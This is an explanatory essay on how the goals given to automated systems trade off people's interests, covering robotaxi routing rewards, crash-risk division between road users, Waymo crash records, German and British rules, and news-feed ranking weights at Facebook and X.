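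Even a few self-driving cars can save time at other people's expense by coordinating their routes. *Equilibria in Routing Games With Connected Autonomous Vehicles May Not Be Strong* (Psarou, Descormier and Kucharski, 2025) describes a simulation of 15 vehicles in which no car could save time by changing route alone. But when three self-driving cars switched together, they arrived sooner, helped by a traffic light that adapts to the flow, and other vehicles arrived later. Psarou and colleagues claim only that such a coalition is possible and don't know how one would form in practice.

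### A weight on other people's delay

The obvious remedy is to make each car count the delay it causes. Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, a paper from October 2026, train simulated self-driving cars to maximize this reward:

reward = −(own travel time) − β × (delay imposed on all other vehicles)

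The weight β sets how much other people's time counts relative to the passenger's. At β = 0, the car takes the fastest route for its passenger, regardless of delays to others. At β = 0.1, it takes a route that is one minute slower only if that saves other vehicles more than ten minutes in total.

To find the delay that one car imposes, the researchers simulate a day's traffic and record every vehicle's travel time. They then rerun the day without that car, keeping all the other vehicles' routes and departure times the same, and add up the differences in travel time. This takes one extra simulation per self-driving car per day of training, or about 4.14 million for about 414 cars over 10,000 days.

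The main test uses the street network of Ingolstadt in Germany, with 1,035 vehicles and four possible routes for each trip. Human drivers learn their routes over 300 simulated days. Self-driving cars then replace 40% of them and learn by trial and error for 10,000 days, and the researchers measure the results over another 100. The table compares travel times with those before the self-driving cars arrived. (The last row is worked out from the differences that the paper reports.)

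| Weight β | Human drivers | Self-driving cars | All vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% slower | 3.7% faster | 0.5% faster |
| 0.1 | 1.1% slower | 3.8% faster | 0.9% faster |
| 0.2 | 1.0% slower | 2.5% faster | 0.4% faster |

The selfish fleet adds about 30 seconds to a human driver's half-hour trip, and the weight of 0.1 cuts this to about 19 seconds. That improvement is around three times the spread between the simulation's three runs, so it is probably real. There is only weak evidence for Psarou and colleagues' further claim that the self-driving cars themselves do better when they take others into account, because their gain rises from 3.74% to 3.79% while the runs differ from one another by about 0.7 percentage points. A safer reading is that a little consideration for others did the fleet no harm that the experiment could detect.

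Doubling the weight to 0.2 helps human drivers by only another 0.1 percentage points, while the self-driving cars lose 1.3 points. The gain for traffic as a whole falls back to roughly its level with a selfish fleet. At 0.5, the overall result is worse still. In the same test with 523 vehicles in Provins, a French town, the overall result worsened at a weight of 1.

This is surprising, because in theory a weight of 1 should minimize total travel time. A car's own travel time plus the delay it causes others is exactly what its trip adds to the total. The cause is probably the way the cars learn. Hundreds of them learn separately, each from a figure that sums small changes across a thousand vehicles and so depends heavily on what the others did that day. A larger weight would amplify that noise. If this is right, the best weight in the simulation depends on how well the cars learn, so it can't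 be used to decide how much other people's time should count.

The simulated human drivers also stopped learning once the self-driving cars arrived, and kept choosing routes at random according to their old habits. Real drivers would notice if a road had become faster and switch to it, which could reduce the gain or spread it more widely. Jamróz and colleagues simulated drivers who did adapt, but those drivers had only two routes. The Ingolstadt result is therefore good evidence that the weight changes who bears the delay, but much weaker evidence of how large the change would be in a real city.

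The weight also creates inequality within the fleet. To save computing time, Psarou and colleagues tried giving the considerate reward only to the cars whose routes affected traffic most. When these cars made up 10% of the fleet, their trips became 0.2% slower than before the changeover, while the selfish cars' trips became 4.2% faster. Passengers who knew which cars were considerate would have reason to avoid them.

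### Routing to win customers

A company may care more about its number of customers than about travel time. *Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos* (Jamróz, Kucharski and Watling, 2025) gives an example of where this could lead. Two identical routes each take 30 minutes, plus 30 minutes multiplied by the share of traffic on that route (the paper uses an abstract unit of time, taken here as 30 minutes). Nine in ten people like being driven, so a minute in a self-driving car bothers them 0.7 times as much as a minute at the wheel. The other tenth dislike it, so a minute in a self-driving car bothers them 1.3 times as much.

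If the operator splits its cars evenly, every trip takes 45 minutes, and the reluctant tenth would rather drive themselves. But the operator can win them over by tossing a coin each morning to choose which of the two routes gets 90% of all traffic. The crowded route then takes 57 minutes and the quiet one 33. The operator always sends the reluctant customers down the quiet route, which feels like 43 minutes to them, and the rest down the crowded one, which feels like 40. People who drive themselves don't know which route will be crowded, so they can expect a 45-minute trip. Everyone therefore prefers the fleet, and the operator has the whole market, although the average trip now takes nearly 55 minutes. Anyone who still drove and had to be on time would need to allow 57 minutes every day.

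The example has a single operator and no live traffic information. An app that showed which route was crowded that morning would undo the scheme, because all the customers would then do better by driving themselves down the quiet route. A rival operator might undo it too. The example shows, though it isn't a forecast, that a rule about how much weight a fleet gives to other people's delay would miss part of the problem, because this operator profits from making travel times unpredictable and average travel time doesn't measure that.

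### What minutes leave out

The delay in the Ingolstadt reward is a sum over vehicles, so it leaves out people who aren't in one. A shortcut through a residential street that saves ten seconds improves the sum, whatever the noise or crash risk to residents. In Battifarano and Qian's Pittsburgh model, the fleet gathers on highways and major roads, which is somewhat reassuring. But that pattern depends on those roads being fast and open to the fleet, and California has closed its freeways to Waymo. A city could ask for a penalty on every mile driven on residential streets, or for a constraint that closes some streets to through trips. The traffic might then move to the next street that the rule doesn't cover, much as the robotaxis outside Chuck Hudson's house did.

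The simulations also leave out empty mileage. Each simulated car makes one person's trip and then disappears, whereas a robotaxi has to drive to its next passenger, a charger or a place to wait. Waymo's half a million rides a week must involve many empty trips. An objective function that counts only passengers' minutes gives these trips no weight, so it will keep empty cars circling near a busy station if that shortens the average wait by a few seconds. Counting vehicle-minutes instead gives an empty robotaxi as much weight as a full bus. Psarou and colleagues' method could account for the delay that an empty car causes, since it compares traffic with and without the car, regardless of who is inside.

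The self-driving cars in Ingolstadt took over the trips of the drivers they replaced, so every district kept its service. A company, however, can choose where to operate, and leaving out a district may improve its figures. Suppose 90 customers in the centre of a city wait 4 minutes each and 10 on the outskirts wait 14, for an average of 5 minutes. If the company stops serving the outskirts, the average falls to 4 because the ten people who lost their ride are no longer included. A maximum wait for every district would prevent this, as long as the rule also covered districts the company would prefer not to serve.

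### The fleets of late 2026

Robotaxi fleets are too small to change a whole city's traffic. The nearly 3,900 cars that Waymo recalled in June were spread across all its cities. The 1,000 or more in Los Angeles share the roads with millions of other cars, so they make up well under 0.1% of the total, far below any threshold in these studies. For now, their effects on traffic are local, for example on a street that many of them use at the same hour. But if the simulations are right, a selfish fleet does the most harm to other drivers while its share is still modest, so a city that waits until fleets are large to consider their routes may act too late. Navigation companies already guide far more vehicles than any robotaxi operator does, and could adopt a fleet-wide goal without adding any cars.

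Public authorities have more power over where these cars go than over what their software minimizes. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles licenses driverless cars, the Public Utilities Commission licenses the passenger service, and cities have little say in either. The department's freeway order barred Waymo from freeways but let it choose its routing goal on all other roads. No regulator is publicly known to have set such a goal for a robotaxi fleet, and it is doubtful that powers designed for road safety would allow one to do so.

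An authority that can charge for road use can influence routes without changing the software. In the two-road town, a bridge toll worth 30 minutes of a driver's time would make the two routes equally attractive when each carries half the traffic, which is the system optimum. Singapore already charges drivers by road and time of day. A toll would apply to both human drivers and fleets, and the authority wouldn't need to see anyone's objective function. But it would also sort people by what they can afford, and those who found it too expensive would spend 60 minutes on the ring road.

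## Dividing crash risk among road users

A self-driving car that has its route still needs a speed, a position in the lane and a distance to keep from other people. A robotaxi passes cyclists every day, and how it passes them affects how much risk each road user bears. If it moves towards the centre line, the cyclist is safer and the oncoming driver is less safe. Philosophers who wrote about these cars often began with a rarer choice that most cars will never face, in which the car can't stop and has to hit one person or another. Millions of people judged such cases in the Moral Machine, an online survey.

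*Risk* here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the severity of the harm. A one-in-a-million chance of an injury that scores 0.8 on a severity scale from 0 to 1 is therefore the same risk as a two-in-a-million chance of an injury that scores 0.4. Not everyone would accept this convention, because many people would take a larger chance of a broken leg to avoid a small chance of death.

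### Four ways to pass a cyclist

In this invented example, a car can take any of four positions on the road as it passes a cyclist. The risks are in an arbitrary unit.

| Position | Passenger | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 | 1 | 8 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| D | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

A rule that protects the passenger first picks A. Maximin picks B, where nobody's risk is above 4. A rule that minimizes total risk picks C. A rule of equal risk picks D, although B is safer for all three people, so pursuing equality alone can make everyone worse off.

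The choice between B and C is harder. Moving from C to B lowers the cyclist's risk by one unit but raises the passenger's by one and the oncoming driver's by 2.5. One argument for C is that most people are passengers, cyclists and drivers at different times, and anyone who spent equal time in each role would be safest if every car chose C. But people don't divide their time equally. A child who cycles to school and never takes a robotaxi always bears the cyclist's risk, while the passenger gets a ride in return for the risk.

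### Leben's Rawlsian algorithm

The philosopher Derek Leben's *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017) defends maximin for emergencies where any action will harm either pedestrians or passengers. The car estimates each person's chance of survival under each action, then picks the action that self-interested people would agree to in John Rawls's *original position*, a fair bargain among people who don't know which of those affected they will be. Leben adopts Rawls's assumption that such people would use maximin, so the car finds the lowest chance of survival under each action and picks the action for which this is highest. The philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2017) says the proposal sounds "eminently feasible" and contrasts it with a "Randian algorithm" that puts the driver's interests above those of pedestrians.

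In *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Keeling (2018) rejects the proposal, and cases in which maximin looks bad are easy to construct. Suppose five people are in danger. If the car brakes, one has a 40% chance of survival and the other four each have a 99% chance. If it swerves, each of the five has a 41% chance. Maximin requires the car to swerve, which raises expected deaths from 0.64 to 2.95.

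It is also doubtful that self-interested people would agree to this. Someone who was equally likely to be any of the five would have an 87% chance of survival if the car braked and only 41% if it swerved. Rawls defended maximin for choosing between whole systems of social institutions without any knowledge of the odds, whereas Leben's algorithm has to estimate the odds first. Other philosophers begin with a similar bargain and conclude that cars should minimize total harm.

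Designers could fix this case by treating small differences as ties, as they can in a strict priority ordering. The software would then count 40% and 41% as equal, compare the next-worst-off people, and brake. Leben's proposal still reflects the fact, which a total leaves out, that the cyclist gains nothing from the oncoming driver's safety.

### A planner for everyday driving

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp at the Technical University of Munich built a planner that combines several of these rules and applies them to ordinary driving as well as emergencies. They describe it in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023). At each step, the software generates many possible paths for the next few moments and estimates the risk each path poses to every road user. It discards paths that are too dangerous, scores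 the rest, follows the best one and starts again.

The planner estimates the probability of a collision using a neural network that predicts where other road users are likely to go. Harm depends mainly on how much a collision would change a person's speed. Suppose a two-tonne car travelling at 36 km/h hits a cyclist riding in the same direction at 18 km/h, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 100 kg. By the planner's formula, the cyclist's speed changes by about 17 km/h and the car's by less than 1 km/h. The planner then uses this change to estimate the probability of serious injury, based on US crash data and separate models for people inside and outside vehicles. It deliberately ignores age, sex and damage to property.

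A constraint called the *maximum acceptable risk* decides which paths are too dangerous. The planner may exceed it only if every available path does, and it then ignores travel time and comfort and considers risk alone. In normal driving it adds the costs of risk, travel time and comfort. The risk part is:

risk cost = w₁ × (average risk) + w₂ × (average gap between two people's risks) + w₃ × (worst possible harm) − w₁ × (discount for responsibility)

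The first term favours low total risk and the second favours equality. Geisslinger and colleagues call the third term maximin, but it differs from Leben's version because it depends on how badly someone could be hurt, however unlikely that is. The last term gives less weight to the risk to anyone responsible for the danger.

If the worst possible harm in the cyclist example is the same in all four positions and nobody is at fault, only the first two terms differ between positions.

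| Position | Average risk | Average gap | Sum with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.67 | 3.33 | 6.00 |
| B | 3.33 | 0.67 | 4.00 |
| C | 2.50 | 3.00 | 5.50 |
| D | 4.50 | 0 | 4.50 |

With equal weights, the planner picks B, which it would not pick using either term alone. If the weight on equality is below about 0.36 times the weight on average risk, the planner picks C. If it is above 1.75 times, the planner picks D, which is worse than B for everyone. Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights only as an example and think the actual weights should come from a social consensus among all road users.

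The discount for responsibility is the most controversial part. It is meant partly to discourage people from stepping in front of a car because they know it will stop. But a child who runs into the road has broken a traffic rule and is also the person most likely to be badly hurt, so the discount would reduce the child's protection while the concern for the worst off would increase it. Geisslinger and colleagues accept that software can't always tell a careless pedestrian from one fleeing danger. They never tested the discount, because the road users in their simulation didn't react to the car.

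They ran the other terms through 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. They compared the ethical planner with a selfish one, which considered only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. Because most risks were close to zero, they looked at the 100 highest for each group of road users. The car's risks were similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Other people's risks were much lower under the ethical planner, especially for pedestrians and cyclists. Pedestrians and cyclists still bore more risk than the car's occupants because a crash would hurt them more.

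These results are less impressive than they look because the ethical planner was built to reduce the same estimates the researchers used to judge it. The harm from crashes that occurred in the simulation is a more independent test, and by that measure pedestrians and cyclists fared about the same under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to errors in their risk model and the small number of crashes. They may be right, but the benefit to pedestrians and cyclists is still unproven.

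### How the car looks to everyone else

In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) object that the Munich planner estimates risk only from the car's point of view. They argue that risk differs between road users because some would be hurt more in a collision and some know less about what the other will do, and that the planner accounts for neither difference. The objection seems unfair about injuries, since the planner's harm model includes both parties' masses and treats people outside vehicles separately. But they are right that the planner ignores what other people can predict about the car. For example, a driver can't predict that a robotaxi hidden in their blind spot is about to cut in, even if the robotaxi's software has calculated that there is plenty of room. Tolksdorf and colleagues also cite a 2023 comment by Kirchmair and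 Paulo, who argued that the Munich team took some ethical principles out of context and that these principles can conflict.

Tolksdorf and colleagues simulated 683 scenarios at junctions, at merges and on an American freeway. In each, the car minimized either its own risk, other people's risk, or the average of the two, while trying to keep to its path and speed. Compared with minimizing only the car's own risk, minimizing the average reduced the risk to each of the others by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7%. Minimizing only other people's risk had the worst overall result, because it put the car at much more risk without consistently making others much safer.

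The balanced setting applies the rule of lowest total risk with better estimates, so in the cyclist example it would pick C. It does not consider which of the other road users bears the risk. The researchers set by hand how well other drivers could predict what the car would do, because models of this are still at an early stage. The scenarios mostly concern vehicles merging, turning and following lanes, so they are weak evidence about cyclists and pedestrians.

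### Caution and traffic flow

If the maximum acceptable risk in the cyclist example is 3.5, the car can't pass, because every position puts somebody above that limit. Following the cyclist at 20 km/h for two kilometres takes 6 minutes, compared with 2.4 minutes at 50 km/h. If ten cars queue behind, the eleven vehicles lose a total of about 40 minutes. Raising the limit to 4 lets the car pass in position B. Like the cap on deaths in the speed-limit example, the risk limit trades safety against time. A limit of zero would prevent the car from driving at all, since all driving involves some risk.

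Caution can also move risk to someone else. The drivers in the queue may lose patience and overtake dangerously, putting the cyclist at risk again. One respondent to a British government call for evidence warned that human drivers might become more aggressive around overcautious cars, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). Neither the Munich simulation nor Tolksdorf and colleagues' could capture this effect, because the other road users in both followed fixed paths.

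Robotaxi companies adjust this balance. In late 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Waymo's cars had begun to drive more assertively. Assertive driving is not necessarily more dangerous. In Tolksdorf and colleagues' merging scenarios, a car that other drivers could predict well took a narrow gap where a less predictable one waited, and on average it travelled slightly further than the selfish car in the same time. But a company could also make its cars more assertive by accepting more risk, and a passenger or another driver would have trouble telling which it had done.

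### Crash records

Crash records show how the risks have turned out for different road users. Waymo publishes an overall comparison with human drivers and a breakdown of injury crashes by type. The table covers crashes up to June 2026, and its human figures are estimates of how many crashes average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Injury crashes | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Difference |
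|---|---|---|---|
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |
| With motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | 82% fewer |
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% fewer |
| Between vehicles, front to rear | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |

Waymo's crash counts for people outside cars are small, but the differences from the human figures are too large to be due to chance. Even if the true number of cyclist crashes were twice Waymo's count, it would still be less than a third of the human figure. By these numbers, the reduction in crashes extends to cyclists and motorcyclists as well as pedestrians.

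The gains look less even among people in vehicles. Crashes that set off an airbag in the Waymo itself are about 95% rarer than the human benchmark. Subtracting these from crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle leaves those in which only somebody else's airbag deployed. That rate falls from about 0.55 to 0.24 per million miles, or a little over half. (The comparison is rough, because the published rates may not cover exactly the same cities.)

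Crashes in which another car hits the robotaxi from behind probably explain much of this difference. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, preprint, November 2026) examines federal crash reports from every operator of automated cars, not only Waymo. Among the more serious rear-end crashes from 2021 to 2024, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal.

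Sudden braking could partly explain why other vehicles hit driverless cars so often. Jang finds no sign of this, because driverless cars were stationary in 52% of the rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven cars. This is weak evidence against it, since a car hit while braking hard is still moving. In other types of crash, driverless cars had stopped far more often than human-driven ones. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, for example, 65% of driverless cars had stopped, compared with 6% of human-driven cars. They may have stopped to avoid a collision or stopped somewhere awkward, and we can't tell which from these figures. Waymo's front-to-rear injury crashes are still about half the human number, so any harm from overcaution hasn't cancelled out the benefit.

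Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because a human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could be hurt, while about half of the driverless crashes in Jang's data involved a car with nobody in it. Among the crashes Jang compared, someone was injured in 28% of the driverless ones and 66% of the human-driven ones. The figure was 44% when the driverless car had passengers, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. This problem mostly doesn't affect the pedestrian and cyclist figures, because the person outside is there whether or not anyone is in the car.

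Jang reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller advantage for Waymo, whose driverless cars were involved in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. This figure covers a broader class of crashes, so the two results don't conflict. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. Waymo's human benchmark also leaves out freeways and includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so careful drivers would do better than it suggests.

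Even reliable crash rates wouldn't show how Waymo trades safety against time. A car with 93% fewer pedestrian crashes might have had 96% fewer if each trip took a minute longer. Only the company could find out how many crashes the extra minute would prevent, by testing other settings.

### What German law requires

In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. The rules put human life above animals and property. In an unavoidable crash, software must not choose between people by age, sex or physical condition, or sacrifice one person to save others. Programming that reduces the number of injuries in general may be acceptable. People who create a traffic risk must not sacrifice those who had no part in it, which seems to rule out sacrificing a pedestrian to save a car's passengers. The rules are not legally binding.

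The law that followed, in force since July 2021, amended the Road Traffic Act to require that an autonomous vehicle's accident-avoidance system give human life the highest priority. If the car can't avoid endangering one life or another, the system may not weigh them by personal characteristics. That rules out favoring the young over the old, but travelling by car or bicycle is hardly a personal characteristic in the way age is. The provision does not include the commission's protection for people who had no part in creating the risk. It also sets no rule for trading small risks against travel time, so it seems to allow any of the four positions in the cyclist example.

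Ordinary traffic law probably protects the cyclist more. German drivers must leave at least 1.5 metres when they overtake a cyclist in town and 2 metres elsewhere, and these distances also constrain self-driving cars. They may rule out position A, but the maker still chooses among the remaining positions.

### What Britain has proposed

Britain is further behind. The Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024 (CMS, *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*), but many of its provisions were not yet in force in January 2026 (Mondaq, *Robotaxis, ADAS And The Regulatory Framework For Self-driving Vehicles In Great Britain*). The Act requires the transport secretary to publish a statement of safety principles and use it to judge whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim for self-driving vehicles that are at least as safe as "careful and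 competent human drivers" and for safer roads overall.

The government published a draft in June 2026, and the consultation closed on 9 September. In October it still had to analyse the responses, and Parliament must approve the final statement before it takes effect, according to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*. A minister wrote in the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026) that the full framework should be ready by late 2027. Meanwhile, companies can apply to run pilot services, but they also need the consent of local transport authorities, according to the Department for Transport's *Passengers one step closer to booking taxi and bus-style self-driving vehicles* (2026). British cities can therefore refuse a pilot service, which Californian cities largely cannot do.

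Two of the ten draft principles concern the division of risk. Under Principle 6, a car should seek to minimize risk to its occupants and other road users while avoiding "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group". Under Principle 7, it should interact safely with everyone, particularly the people most at risk, and be considerate around pedestrians, cyclists and others. In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport And Centre For Connected And Autonomous*, Clinch and Chamberlayne object on behalf of their law firm that this wording is too weak. They want cars to take active steps to minimize risk, and they say being "considerate" sounds like less than the careful and competent standard requires.

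The draft sets no numerical target for safety. *Automated vehicles* explains that early deployments will be too small to produce enough data, that a fair benchmark is hard to choose, and that crash statistics arrive too late to help decide whether to authorize a car. These are good reasons not to require a particular crash rate for authorization, but weaker reasons for leaving "disproportionate" undefined, since the government could explain how it would compare the risks to different groups without setting a crash target.

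Suppose a careful human driver passing the cyclist would impose risks of 3 on the passenger, 5 on the cyclist and 3 on the oncoming driver. Position A lowers the total from 11 to 8 but raises the cyclist's risk by a fifth, so whether the draft permits it depends on the meaning of "disproportionate". Positions B and C make nobody less safe than the human driver would, but all the improvement goes to the cyclist under B and to the people in cars under C, so neither literally improves safety "for all". The draft doesn't specify how large each group's share has to be, or how long a car should wait behind the cyclist before passing.

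## Choosing what a news feed ranks first

Nearly everyone wants less delay and fewer injuries on the road, even if they disagree about how much delay a safer road is worth. News feeds lack measures that are so easy to agree on. Their software relies mostly on *engagement*, which means users' recorded actions, such as clicks, likes, comments and shares. A comment counts the same whether the story taught the reader something or made them furious. Engineers still have to decide how many likes a comment is worth, and their choice affects what millions of people read.

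### How a post gets its place

X (2026) describes the ranking of its "For You" feed in a guide to its published code. When a user opens the app, the software gathers candidates, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers whose posts match the user's past behaviour. It drops duplicates, old posts and anything by people the user has blocked. A model then predicts the probability that this user will take each of 15 actions on each remaining post, among them liking it, replying, reposting, lingering over it, following its author and reporting it. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results:

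score = Σ (weight × probability of the action)

Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights, so a post that seems likely to provoke them moves down. The software also lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly, sorts all the posts by score, and removes spam and violent material from the top of the list. The score is a weighted sum like the one for speed limits, and the removals are constraints.

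A hypothetical example, using counts of likes and comments instead of predictions, shows how much the ranking depends on the weights. A photograph of a puppy has 100 likes and 2 comments, while a post accusing the mayor of lying has 20 likes and 10 comments.

| A comment counts as | Puppy | Mayor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 like | 102 | 30 |
| 10 likes | 120 | 120 |
| 30 likes | 160 | 320 |

The mayor post ranks above the puppy post if a comment counts for more than 10 likes. People can set that number without having a view on either subject.

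### Facebook's weights after 2018

In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would give priority to posts that "spark conversations and meaningful interactions between people" (Mosseri, 2018, *Bringing People Closer Together*). It also had a commercial reason, according to internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and employees feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*). The company's new measure, "meaningful social interactions", gave a like 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text 5, and a "significant" comment 30. With those weights, the mayor post gets twice as many points as the puppy post.

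Metz recounts in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that Facebook chose the numbers in a little over a month. It asked more than 69,000 people in five countries which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. It also used experiments, in which some posts got extra likes or comments, to predict how much more their writers would post afterwards. The weights therefore reflected what kept people posting as well as what they found meaningful. Survey respondents cared more about who responded to them than about how, so Facebook multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.3 for strangers. If only strangers had reacted to the mayor post, its 320 points would fall to 96, and the puppy post would rank first again, provided its likes came from friends.

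The change slowed the decline in comments, but some publishers and political parties said that it rewarded anger. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had raised the negative share of its posts from 50% to 80%. The party had an interest in blaming Facebook, but Hagey and Horwitz report similar complaints from Spain, Taiwan and India, and a Facebook analysis in November 2018 found that links with more negative comments got more clicks. Many publishers also lost readers. In the first half of 2018, traffic fell by 13% at BuzzFeed and 46% at Breitbart compared with the previous six months, though other factors may have contributed.

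The weight given to the anger emoji has the best-documented history of any weight. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, report that Facebook counted an angry reaction as five likes in 2017, four in 2018, one and a half in 2020 and zero from September 2020. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* argues that their headline is misleading because all five new emojis, including "love", had the higher weight. Click counts support this objection. Users clicked "angry" about 429 million times a week and "love" about 11 billion times, so at five points each, love would have added about 25 times as many points as anger. But the angry clicks were concentrated on particular posts, and Facebook's researchers found in 2019 that these posts were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news.

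After Facebook cut the weight of the anger reaction to zero, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity did not fall, according to the company's data scientists. Facebook changed other weights at about the same time and stopped counting one-character comments, which had each been worth 15 likes, so the cut may not explain all of the improvement. Staff considered public relations as well as the evidence. A document from July 2020 shows that they consulted the communications team about whether zero or half a point would be easier to defend in public.

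Facebook had turned down other changes because they might reduce engagement. In April 2020 a team proposed that Facebook stop favouring posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. The company had already done this for civic and health information, where the change reduced false content. Mark Zuckerberg was willing to test it more widely but, according to the team leader's memo, not to launch it "if there was a material tradeoff" with meaningful social interactions. This is close to a strict priority ordering with engagement first, in which small losses of engagement count as ties and Facebook would reduce misinformation only if engagement barely fell.

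Another fault was that Facebook used a multiplier where it needed a limit. When its software classified a post as harmful, it could cut the post's score in half. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few scored as much as a billion, and half of that was still enough to put a post at the top of the feed.

### What X has published

Twitter (now X) released part of its ranking code in 2023. *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reports one reading of the weights, in which a reply was worth 27 retweets or 54 likes. Platforms change such numbers often, and Twitter had already updated the file of weights once by the time the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* appeared.

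X's May 2026 guide gives the formula without the weights. The company published the weights in August, along with the code that filters posts, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. Outside researchers could train and run the scoring system themselves before the release, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026). X withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules because it did not want to help people evade them.

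Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that copying a link to a post counts for 40 likes in the new weights. Each weight is multiplied by the probability of the action, so link copying can still add less to a post's score than liking. If a user has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.1% chance of copying its link, liking adds 0.1 to the score and copying adds 0.04.

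The weights also can't explain everything the feed favours. X says that it has removed every hand-designed feature, and that a model trained on users' behaviour now judges what is relevant to them. If that model predicts more reposts for posts by one party's supporters, those posts will rank higher even though no weight is tied to politics. The tilt towards conservative content that Gauthier and colleagues found in 2023 could have arisen this way or another, and a list of weights would not show which.

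### What users do and what they say they want

Engagement would be a good proxy if people engaged mostly with posts they were glad to have seen. Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested this on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025). In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each of 806 users and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The users rated all the tweets in random order without being told how each had been selected.

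The study measures differences in standard deviations, which are based on how much ratings vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones (by 0.47) and more hostility to the other political side (by 0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about that side (by 0.17). Overall, users wanted tweets like the ranked ones slightly more (by 0.06), but they valued the ranked political tweets less than the recent ones (by 0.18). At least for politics, the ranking reflected what people reacted to more than what they said they wanted.

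Milli and colleagues also ranked the same tweets by what users said they wanted. They gave each tweet 1 point if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the top ten. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because the ranking removed tweets from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, which suggests that people dislike hostility mainly when it is aimed at them.

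Since the scale has only three values, many tweets tie, and breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced the hostility without adding to the one-sidedness. Strict priority ordering works here because users' answers often tie, whereas totals of hours or deaths rarely do. But the researchers had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement, so a platform with millions of posts could get a different result.

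### Public values in the formula

Asking users what they want still leaves out everyone else the ranking affects. Public broadcasters and newspapers have long claimed to serve citizens as well as customers, and some researchers want rankings to serve both too. Bastian, Trilling and Makhortykh (2026), in *Incorporation of Journalistic Approaches Into Algorithm Design*, call diversity one of the most important values for news recommendation but note that it is hard to put into code, because it could mean a variety of sources, a variety of interpretations or something else.

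The legal scholar Natali Helberger argues that what counts as diverse news depends on what one thinks democracy is for. She distinguishes four models of democracy. In a liberal democracy, news helps people pursue their own interests, so a personal selection is fine. In a participatory democracy, citizens need to know about the same public issues and hear the range of views in society. In a deliberative democracy, news should present rival arguments on equal terms and in a calm tone. The critical model favours voices that the usual coverage neglects, even if they are angry.

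Sanne Vrijenhoek and colleagues turned these ideas into a set of measures called RADio (2022). Each compares two distributions, for example the shares of political viewpoints in a recommended list and in all the articles available that day. If P and Q are the two distributions and M is their average, one standard measure of the distance between them is:

divergence = ½ Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/M(x)) + ½ Σ Q(x) log₂(Q(x)/M(x))

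The divergence is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they have nothing in common. RADio also gives more weight to articles near the top. Suppose half the day's articles present the government's view and half the opposition's, and a list has two of each, with both government articles first. The list is perfectly balanced if every article counts equally. If each article is instead weighted by one divided by its rank, the government's view gets 72% of the weight and the divergence is about 0.04. Alternating the articles, with a government article still first, lowers that share to 64% and the divergence to about 0.01.

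The formula doesn't determine which distribution to aim for. Suppose three parties hold 60%, 30% and 10% of the seats in parliament, and a feed has room for 60 political posts. A participatory ranking might show 36, 18 and 6 posts from their supporters, while a deliberative one might show 20 from each. Under the deliberative ranking, the largest party would have 16 fewer posts and the smallest 14 more. Each of these two parties could reasonably call the ranking it prefers diverse.

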